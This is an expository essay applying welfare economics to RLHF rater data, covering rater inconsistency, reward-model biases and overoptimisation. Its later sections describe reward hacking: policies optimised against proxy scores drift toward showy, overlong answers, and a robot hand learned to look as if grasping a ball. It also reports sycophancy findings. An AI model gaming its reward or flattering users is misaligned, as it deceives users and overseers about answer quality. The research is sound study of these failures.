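Suppose a patient can have surgery, radiotherapy or no treatment. He chooses surgery when his doctor says that 90 of every 100 patients survive the operation, but radiotherapy when she says that 10 of every 100 die from it. He never declines treatment when either is available. The rule therefore ranks both treatments above no treatment, but it doesn't rank surgery against radiotherapy, because he chose each when the other was available. Someone deciding for him can rule out no treatment but needs other grounds for choosing between the two treatments.

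The rule also works for some choices that no utility function fits. Suppose a reader chooses a brief answer over a thorough one, a thorough one over a funny one, and a funny one over a brief one, and picks the brief answer from all three. The brief answer then ranks above the thorough one, and the thorough one above the funny one. She has chosen each of the brief and funny answers when the other was available, so the rule leaves those two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking can never run in a circle. If it did, each option in the circle would be ruled out by another, and she could choose nothing when those were the only options.

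An economist has to decide which features of a situation belong to the options themselves. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour would, so it belongs to the option. The time at which a person decides belongs to the act of choosing, which makes it an ancillary condition. Whether an answer appears on the left or the right of a rater's screen is also an ancillary condition, but a bulleted layout belongs to the answer, because the user will see it too. An economist applying this test would therefore respect a rater's liking for bullets, even if the rater herself would dismiss it as a reading habit.

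That follows from never overruling a choice. If the man with the tight chest picks the reassuring answer under every wording of the question, the rule ranks it above the advice to see a doctor. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to exclude some choices when judging welfare, such as those made in confusion or under manipulation. If the patient misread the leaflet about survival rates, we could ignore that choice and rank radiotherapy above surgery. But we would need to know that he had misread it, and we couldn't learn that from his choices alone.

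### Recovering the preference behind a mistake

Many behavioural economists go further and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on had she reasoned correctly, treating departures from the standard theory of rational choice as errors. Critics call this preference purification.

One way to separate welfare from choice is to correct for mistakes in how people weigh probabilities. Suppose a patient reports that nine more years of life for certain would be exactly as good to her as an even chance of 25 years or immediate death. If immediate death has a utility of 0 and 25 years a utility of 1, her answer taken at face value gives nine years a utility of 0.5. But suppose experiments suggest that people like her treat an even chance as though it were about 42%. An economist who regards this as a mistake will correct the utility of nine years to 0.42.

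The correction can reverse the advice she gets. Suppose her real choice is between nine certain years and a treatment that gives her a 45% chance of 25 years and otherwise kills her. The treatment scores higher on the corrected figures, 0.45 to 0.42, but she would refuse it, since she was only just willing to take the gamble at 50%. The economist would say that she is misjudging the odds and that the corrected figures reflect what she wants. She might reply that she understood the odds and cares a lot about certainty.

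Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes a strange picture of the mind, in which each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. An economist who removes the distortions expects to find the inner agent's preferences. But psychology may give no reason to think such preferences exist.

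A common example in this literature is a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He knows what both contain and how they will affect his weight. He hasn't made a false inference, so it is unclear what correcting his reasoning would change. Perhaps he wants whichever one he sees first. An economist who says he really prefers fruit may be relying on her own views about health.

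Defenders of purification reply that they don't need the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences are those that would make a person's attitudes coherent, and they needn't already exist in her head. This reply helps if the customer has been trying to lose weight and scolds himself after every slice of cake, because his other attitudes then favour the fruit, but not if he likes both equally well and has no such plans. There is also disagreement about who holds the view under attack. *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues' reply to Hausman, clarifies their account of behavioural welfare economics and acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse it.

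The critique seems strongest where a choice depends only on wording or position, as in the cafeteria. It is much weaker where the person lacks a fact, because we can tell her the fact and let her choose again. We need a theory of an inner agent only when we correct her choice without asking her.

### Comparing choices with other evidence of welfare

Economists have also tested how far choices diverge from other signs of welfare. In a survey published in 2012, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described pairs of options to about 2,700 people, including patients in a Denver waiting room, students at Cornell University and a national telephone sample. In one scenario, the first job paid $80,000 a year and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but allowed only six hours. The researchers asked people which job they would choose and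 which would make them happier or more satisfied with their lives.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. This is good evidence that people usually choose what they expect to be good for them, at least in decisions they can easily picture. But the disagreements were systematic. More people chose the better-paid job than expected it to make them happier. Their expectations about sense of purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status helped explain their choices, even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness.

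These choices were hypothetical, but the same team found a similar pattern in a real decision. For a 2014 paper, they surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. The students also predicted how happy and how satisfied with their lives they would be at each one. The researchers estimated how much weight features such as prestige had in the official rankings and in the predictions of happiness, and the two sets of weights differed substantially. Predictions of life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than predictions of happiness did.

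A hedonist might conclude that some of the students chose badly, but on the preference-satisfaction theory they may have chosen well if they wanted prestige for its own sake. Both surveys also measured expected happiness, and people can be wrong about what will make them happy. So the results show that choice and expected happiness can differ, but not which one to trust when they conflict.

In a 2020 paper on Facebook, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow measured what happened to people afterwards. They recruited 2,743 American users in the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100 and the mean about $180. Of the 61% who would accept less than $102, the researchers randomly assigned some to deactivate for $102.

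An economist who relied on choices would conclude from these prices that Facebook was worth a good deal to its users. But the people who gave it up became slightly happier, more satisfied with their lives, and less depressed and anxious. Their score on a combined index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations relative to the control group. About 80% of them said deactivating had been good for them, and they went on using Facebook less for weeks after the payments ended. The price they would accept for another four weeks without it also fell by up to 14%.

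One explanation is that people overestimate how much they will miss something they use every day. In support of this, people who had tried life without Facebook put a lower price on it, but the fall was modest and most still wanted substantial payment to stay off it. They may have valued things that the well-being index didn't include. For example, people who deactivated knew less about current news, which is a loss on many objective-list theories and to anyone who wants to be informed. Participants also knew they had quit, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected. The researchers found no clear effect on mood when they texted people at random moments to ask about it.

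Allcott and a much larger team ran a later experiment around the 2020 election and found effects in the same direction. Deactivating Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved an index of emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04. These small effects suggest that the first result wasn't a fluke, and also that the average user wasn't suffering much harm that deactivation could undo.

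Choices can also mislead because they depend on what everyone else is doing. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jimenez and Christopher Roth studied this in a 2023 working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than a thousand American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept their accounts. They then asked how much the students would need to be paid, or would pay, for the whole group to deactivate, including themselves. The researchers told the students that their answers could have real consequences.

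On average, users wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok on their own and $47 to leave Instagram on their own. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 in the case of Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. A student might keep TikTok to avoid missing out on what her friends were talking about, while wishing that none of them had it.

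The students in this study could have answered as they did without being confused or addicted. Each was better off keeping the account as long as the others kept theirs, but most could still have been better off in a world without the app. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, the answers don't conflict because the two questions offered different options. A comparison between two chatbot answers is limited in the same way as a student's choice to keep the account, because it holds everyone else's use fixed. If other applicants use a chatbot to polish their job applications, each applicant has a good reason to prefer the more polished letter, even if they would all have been happier had everyone written their own.

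### What rater data would have to include

Developers can fit a reward model to an ordinary comparison record alone, but they could not use any of the methods above to infer anyone's welfare from it. Those methods would require different data, in some cases from different people.

To apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule, a developer would have to show the same person the same pair of answers several times, varying the wording of the question and the position of the answers, and record these variations. The developer would also have to decide how to treat random choices. If a rater picks answer A 90% of the time and B the other 10%, then on a strict reading the rule ranks neither above the other, because she has chosen each when the other was available. Treating the 10% as mistakes may be sensible, but it needs a justification, such as evidence that she was tired or had misread something.

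Correcting mistakes requires evidence about each choice beyond the choice itself. A developer could ask an expert to list the important differences between two answers, show the list to the rater and let her choose again. If she switches to the advice to see a doctor after reading that the other answer leaves out a warning, the developer has evidence that her first choice was a mistake, which more quick comparisons wouldn't have provided. But she may not have a preference to recover if she switches only when the order of the answers is reversed.

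The happiness surveys suggest asking people both which answer they would choose and which would leave them better off. It makes more sense to put the second question to users than to paid raters. But even users can only predict whether they will be better off. To find out what happened to them, a developer would need something closer to the Facebook experiment, randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot and measuring how they were doing some weeks later. Where one person's use affects others, the developer would also need to ask about rules for everybody, as the TikTok study did.

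Adding up welfare across users would require the most. A developer who relied on Harsanyi's theorem would need to know users' preferences between gambles, and would still have to justify the weight they gave each person.

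## What raters' choices record and what trained reward models respond to

Few preference datasets record the same person judging the same thing twice, so developers usually can't tell whether a rater would repeat her choice. Two datasets allow a partial check. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the answers on a scale up to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm).

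Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used both datasets in *Position* to ask whether ratings reflect genuine preferences. Neither dataset records choices between two answers the way RLHF usually does, and the PluriHarms raters judged prompts without seeing answers. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the comparisons that train reward models.

### How often raters contradict themselves

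The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). In an appendix, they report a rate of about 55% for a far larger pool of PRISM pairs.

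These rates probably overstate how often people changed their minds. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had both identical prompts and identical answers. In most of the others, the person may have scored the answers differently because they were different. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought a careful rater should score one prompt higher than the other in four of those pairs. For example, one prompt asks how a school records pupils' grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps.

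The other three pairs, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent, are a better test. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Large differences were rare for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, but common for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, and one person scored them 100 and 0. A rater could reasonably disagree that these two are equivalent, because one includes the phrase "ignoring alarms". Still, most people were fairly consistent, and wording mattered most when the subject was technical.

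In 44 of the PRISM cases, someone had scored exactly the same answer twice, at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by their likely cause:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases):** the person had no real view and gave a score because the task required one. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- **Constructed preferences (14 cases):** the person formed a view on the spot from whatever came to mind. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same rater, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
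- **Measurement artifacts (4 cases):** the person seems to have misread the answer or the task. One rater gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the question.
- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case):** the person seemed to have real but mixed feelings about a chatbot agreeing with a political statement.

The researchers chose all 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The sorting also depended on what the researchers could imagine someone caring about. They counted all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a reason to rate such an exchange high or low.

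The general idea has better support from political surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same policy question again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that RLHF raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about contested judgements, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

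### Random errors and shared leanings

Inconsistent raters do limited damage if their errors are random. Suppose 55% of careful raters prefer the answer that tells the man with the tight chest to see a doctor. If a fifth of all raters pick at random instead, the better answer still wins 54% of comparisons, and a reward model with enough data will rank it first. But if that fifth always pick the more confident-sounding answer, and that is the reassuring one, the better answer wins only 44%. More data of the same kind would make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

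Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency does skew ratings in one direction. For each PluriHarms rater, they compared the variation in her scores within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, with the variation in random samples of her ratings. People whose scores varied less within themes rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. The paper's main result is that removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

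The detailed results suggest a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure matches the sum of these two counts, but only the first shows the effect of removing inconsistent raters. PluriHarms also contains far more borderline prompts than ordinary data because its designers wanted to study disagreement, and verdicts on borderline prompts are the easiest to reverse.

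Varied scores within a theme also may not indicate inconsistency. Prompts about child harm range from mild to very serious, so a rater who distinguishes between them will have more varied scores than one who scores every mention of the subject near 100. The "consistent" raters may look stricter partly because the measure counts uniformly high scores as consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

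Earlier studies of chatbot answers give stronger evidence that raters lean the same way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones, and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive ones. They also found that factual accuracy counted for too little in overall preference scores. This pattern would favour the reassuring answer about chest pain, since a rater with no medical training may take its confidence as a sign that it is correct.

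Raters also tend to favour agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and found that matching the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters would choose. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. In a separate test, people compared answers that corrected a common misconception with persuasive answers that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to recognise.

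Mark Steyvers and colleagues later found a similar effect of length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the longer explanations were no more accurate.

### What the developer asks raters to do

Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare routes in a map game much like the one Knox and colleagues used. The researchers tried three ways of getting people to apply a chosen standard, such as the points collected so far or the quality of the decisions.

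In one experiment, people saw how each route scored on the chosen standard, and their choices came close to following it. Developers can't do this in practice because they don't know a rater's values in advance. Training people to apply a standard worked about as well. But when people had to use that training on a new task, they no longer followed one of the standards, possibly because the work was tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some standards and settings.

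None of these changes altered the goal of the game, but people chose differently, so their choices reflected the standard they were using as well as what they valued. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people judged differently when they believed they were training a system, and sometimes overrode their own opinion to teach it a norm.

Routes on a map are unlike advice about chest pain, and the different standards usually lead a rater to the same judgment of a single answer. But if instructions have similar effects on chatbot raters, a developer who teaches them to check for missing warnings could get comparisons that are better evidence of an answer's quality but worse evidence of which answer the raters themselves would like to receive.

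Vague instructions leave raters to choose their own standard. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Repeating items would not reveal the problem, because each rater could give an answer the same score every time. Pooling their choices would combine three different measurements, even if all three raters agreed about what makes an answer informative, supportive or easy to act on.

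### How often reward models pick the correct answer

A reward model can be more reliable than any single rater, because it learns from many people's choices and their random mistakes partly cancel out. The most direct way to test what it has learned is to have it score answers whose quality is already known. *RewardBench 2* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly gives a reward model one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best reward models at its release averaged about 76% across subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. They did much worse when the good answer differed only in following an exact instruction. The scores of preference-trained reward models therefore contain a lot of information about correctness, but they also miss a lot.

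*RM-Bench* (2024), by Yantao Liu and colleagues, tests whether reward models prefer a right answer to a wrong one written in a fancier style. Each wrong answer differs from the right one by a small error, and both come in a short version, a long plain version and a long version with headings and lists. When the wrong answer had the fancier style, even the best reward models picked the right one only 46.6% of the time on average, slightly worse than guessing.

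That weakness can be partly fixed. The strongest model in Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 series of open reward models, scored about 96% overall on RM-Bench, according to its developers. They credited a much larger set of comparisons, which people and AI systems had checked together. The result is evidence against the idea that training on comparisons inevitably produces a measure of style. But the developers ran the tests themselves, on a public benchmark that checks for known kinds of error.

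### What raises a score

Benchmarks measure how often a reward model is right, but not which features of an answer it rewards. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Its training data included Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, which an earlier version had not used. The earlier version scored the human's choice higher in 57% of the 160,800 pairs, and the later one did so in 74%. The later version's scores therefore failed to match the human's choice in 26% of these pairs, even though it was trained on them, including 8% where the earlier version's scores had matched.

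Some of these disagreements may be the raters' mistakes. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features, and its labels showed no overall difference in helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Where they did show a difference, they favoured the human's choice in 86% of pairs when both reward models agreed with the human, but in only 34% when both disagreed. A reward model trained on thousands of other comparisons could pick the better answer where a rater chose carelessly. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models might also share a bias, and Revel and colleagues warn against circular reasoning when researchers use one language model to check another.

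They also estimated how much each feature changes a score when the others stay the same. Before training on Anthropic's data, harmless answers scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. Afterwards they scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. Training moved the scores towards the qualities Anthropic wanted, but still left some reward for style.

A further test found that the reward model was slightly sensitive to tone. Another language model rewrote the answers in a random 1% of the pairs, changing the tone while trying to keep the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the labelled changes, only a change in how positive an answer sounded significantly predicted new disagreements. If a preferred answer became less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13%.

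In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model's vocabulary has between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. Most of the high-scoring answers were sensible. One model scored "LOVE" highest, and another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. Positive words generally scored higher than negative ones, and the pattern reversed, as it should, when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever.

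Other patterns are harder to defend. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive each word was, the researchers still found a significant effect in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question and in eight for the "worst" question. Words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", came near the bottom of some rankings, alongside slurs and words for violent crimes. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared mostly in rejected answers when raters were judging harmlessness. A reward model could then learn to give the word itself a low score, even in text that isn't hateful. Developers rarely document their training data well enough for outsiders to confirm this.

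The researchers also compared the models' rankings with people's votes on EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among more than 7,000 items. The average Kendall's τ between a model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29. This statistic is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.29 means that about 65% of pairs were in the same order. For two reward models, the figure was about 78%. People ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average.

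EloEverything's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures. A person who ranks the universe above unconditional love may also be answering a different question from the one the models got. The overall gap between people and models is therefore weak evidence of error, but it is hard to think of a harmless interpretation of the question that would explain the gap for "Black people". One-word answers are also unlike anything a chatbot normally writes, so the experiment doesn't show how much these effects matter in a full paragraph. They could matter more once a policy is optimised for high scores. When the researchers searched for high-scoring short phrases, "LIFE." with two stray asterisks in front of it scored 9.4 points on the same model where "LOVE" had scored 4.6.

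### Values inherited from pretraining

Some of what a reward model rewards may come from the language model it started as. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model ranked words more similarly, even after accounting for how well each did on the first version of RewardBench. The base model's effect was small compared with that of RewardBench performance. The bonus for common words also suggests that the base model has an influence, because a language model learns from ordinary text which words are common, and raters have no obvious reason to prefer them.

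A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), tested this more directly by comparing reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about agency, such as freedom and success, while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about closeness to other people, such as love and friendship. The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on the same comparisons in the same way, and it was already visible in the original Llama and Gemma models.

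Raters' comparisons constrain a reward model's scores only where the raters have made relevant choices. If few comparisons involved a conflict between independence and closeness, the base model's tendencies can determine which side the scores favour. Two developers with different base models could then buy identical data and end up with scores that favour different advice for someone deciding whether to move away from her family. Both sets of scores would be consistent with the raters' choices, because the raters never judged that question.

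### Why agreement with new choices is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out choices, which are rater comparisons kept out of its training data. High agreement between the model's scores and these choices is good evidence for the first of the four steps, from a score to the choice a rater would make. It can't establish the other steps, because the held-out choices come from the same kind of raters, working with the same instructions and screen. Anything that consistently misleads those raters will affect the test choices as well as the training data.

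Suppose a developer holds out 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. The correct answer is the more confident one in 60 pairs. Raters pick the more confident answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is correct. A reward model that measures only confidence will match the raters' choices in 80 pairs and score the correct answer higher in 60. A reward model that measures only correctness will score the correct answer higher in all 100, but it will match the raters' choices in about 56 (48 of the 60 pairs in which the correct answer is more confident, and 8 of the other 40). A developer who wants correct answers but chooses the model that best matches the raters will choose the one that measures only confidence.

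Showing raters some comparisons twice is a cheap first check, because choices they don't repeat are poor evidence of anything lasting. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 job. But this only measures whether raters are consistent, and they can be consistently biased towards confident answers. Showing that a score tracks a further good requires evidence from outside the comparisons.

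Questions with known answers provide such evidence for correctness. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 leading language models by how often they answered standard benchmark questions correctly, then by how each of two reward models scored their answers to open-ended questions from visitors to Arena. One reward model was Arena's own, trained on more than five million human preferences, and the other came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The table gives the correlation of each ranking with the ranking by correct answers, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It also includes Arena's public leaderboards, which rank models by visitors' votes.

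| Ranking of the 18 models by | Coding | Mathematics | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors' votes on Arena | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Scores from Arena's reward model | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Scores from the Skywork reward model | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

People's votes track correctness fairly well, and so do the scores of Arena's reward model, which was trained on a very large number of votes. This supports treating the score as fallible evidence of quality. Arena's model also seems to preserve most of the votes' information about correctness, though it loses some in mathematics. The Skywork model does much worse, even though its series did so well on RM-Bench, so a good result on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a useful score for other kinds of answers. The model is fairly small and the answers came from the most capable systems available, so it may have been unable to assess them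 accurately.

The correlations could understate or overstate the connection. The two rankings use different questions, so a model could rightly rank high in one and lower in the other. Correlations across only 18 models are also imprecise. RLHF uses the score of each answer, but a ranking of models averages over hundreds of answers, which can hide frequent errors in scoring individual answers.

There was no answer key for everyday questions. When Li and colleagues applied their method to 500 of them, the rankings based on the two reward models had a correlation of only 0.25. At least one of the reward models must be a poor guide to what makes an everyday answer good, but the scores don't show which. Most requests for personal advice have no answer key either.

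For such questions, a developer can compare the scores with the judgements of people who know more than the raters, such as doctors when the question is about symptoms. But doctors may share leanings too, and their rankings wouldn't show what happened to patients who followed the advice.

A developer can also change one thing in an answer and see how the score moves. For example, she could remove the sentence about the ambulance from the sound answer about chest pain, then put it back and add a spelling mistake. If the spelling mistake lowers the score more, the score gives the wrong things too much weight, however well it predicts the next rater's choice. But this method finds only the faults that somebody has thought to test for, and a rater who doesn't know that the ambulance sentence matters would never suggest testing the answer without it.

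## What happens to quality when a preference score is optimised

Optimisation finds a reward model's faults more thoroughly than testers do. Training moves a policy towards whichever answers score highest, including kinds that no rater has compared. If the reward model overrates some of these, the policy learns to write them. A score can therefore track quality well on the answers a language model ordinarily writes and still lead training towards bad ones.

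### A good score that fails under optimisation

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a numerical example with three possible answers to one prompt. To make the numbers concrete, suppose the prompt comes from the man with tightness in his chest. The plain answer gives sound advice, the vague answer gives part of that advice, and the showy answer offers warm sympathy and confident headings but very little advice.

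| Answer | Starting probability | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Vague | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Showy | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Quality here means the probability that an answer is acceptable. The score is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature, which raters happened to reward but doesn't help the user. The showy answer has so much of this feature that it scores slightly higher than the plain one.

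This score does well on ordinary tests. Its correlation with quality is 0.88 across the starting model's answers, and given two different answers, it ranks the better one higher 92% of the time. It is wrong only when one of the two is the showy answer, which the starting model writes one time in fifty.

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. With λ at 0.05, the vague answer's weight relative to the plain one shrinks to 6% of what it was, because exp(−0.14/0.05) = 0.06. The showy answer's relative weight grows by half, because exp(0.02/0.05) = 1.5. The policy then writes the plain answer 89% of the time and each of the others about 5%. Gans gives the mean quality only at the start and in the limit as λ approaches zero, so the means for values of λ in between are new calculations from his numbers.

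| λ | Share of showy answers | Mean score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The mean score rises throughout the table, while quality rises and then collapses. At first, training mostly takes probability away from the vague answer, which is worse than the plain one and also scores lower. Once the vague answer is rare, training mostly moves probability from the plain answer to the showy one, which scores higher but is worse. The correlation of 0.88 was calculated on a mixture of answers that the policy no longer writes.

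A little more optimisation of this kind raises mean quality only if score and quality are positively correlated among the answers the policy currently writes. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive a matching condition for a method that samples several answers and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring answers better odds. Quality peaks where the covariance between quality and score among the picked answers reaches zero.

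The same thing can happen without any training. In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n answers to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. In Gans's example, the highest-scoring of four answers has a mean quality of 0.84, but the highest-scoring of a hundred has a mean of only 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that at least one of the hundred is showy. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

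### The founding experiment

Testing whether real reward models behave like this requires quality judgements on a huge number of answers, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated these "gold scores" as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and optimised answers against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

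They tried best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. With both methods, the proxy score went on rising after the gold score had peaked and begun to fall. To describe the curves, they measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n and is only about 10 at n = 60,000. The gain in gold score, R, closely followed these formulas:

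best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. A larger a makes the initial gain faster, and a larger b makes the gain run out sooner. On the best-of-n curve, R peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

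Larger proxies led to a higher peak in the gold score and a slower decline after it. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

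Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. The two methods looked much more alike in plots of gold scores against proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score falls. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain it. Suppose the score is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Then

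expected quality of an answer with score s = s · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

If quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. A developer who took the score at face value would overestimate the gain, but average quality would never fall. This result depends on how the noise is distributed. A 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, cited by Khalaf and colleagues, showed that RLHF can fail despite a KL penalty if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution.

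Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. In their other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

The study by Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgment, and measured how far a small reward model's scores diverged from the larger one's as answers were optimised for the small model's score. It is often cited as evidence that optimising a preference score eventually makes answers worse for people, but it did not test the answers on people. The larger model may score strange answers wrongly. People might not have agreed that answers from late in optimisation were worse, and they might equally have found fault with answers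 near the peak of the larger model's score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimisation can also come from a mismatch between labels and what people want, which their design leaves out. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### Methods with no separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation still occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

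With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on only a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, though a simple quadratic curve fitted about equally well.

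A DPO policy implicitly scores an answer as λ times the log of the ratio of its probability for that answer to the starting model's. Training raises this score for chosen answers relative to rejected ones. It also raises the scores of answers that resemble the chosen ones, whether or not the shared features make them good. Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest model relied most heavily on length. Correcting for length changed the curves but didn't prevent overoptimisation, so length wasn't the only cause.

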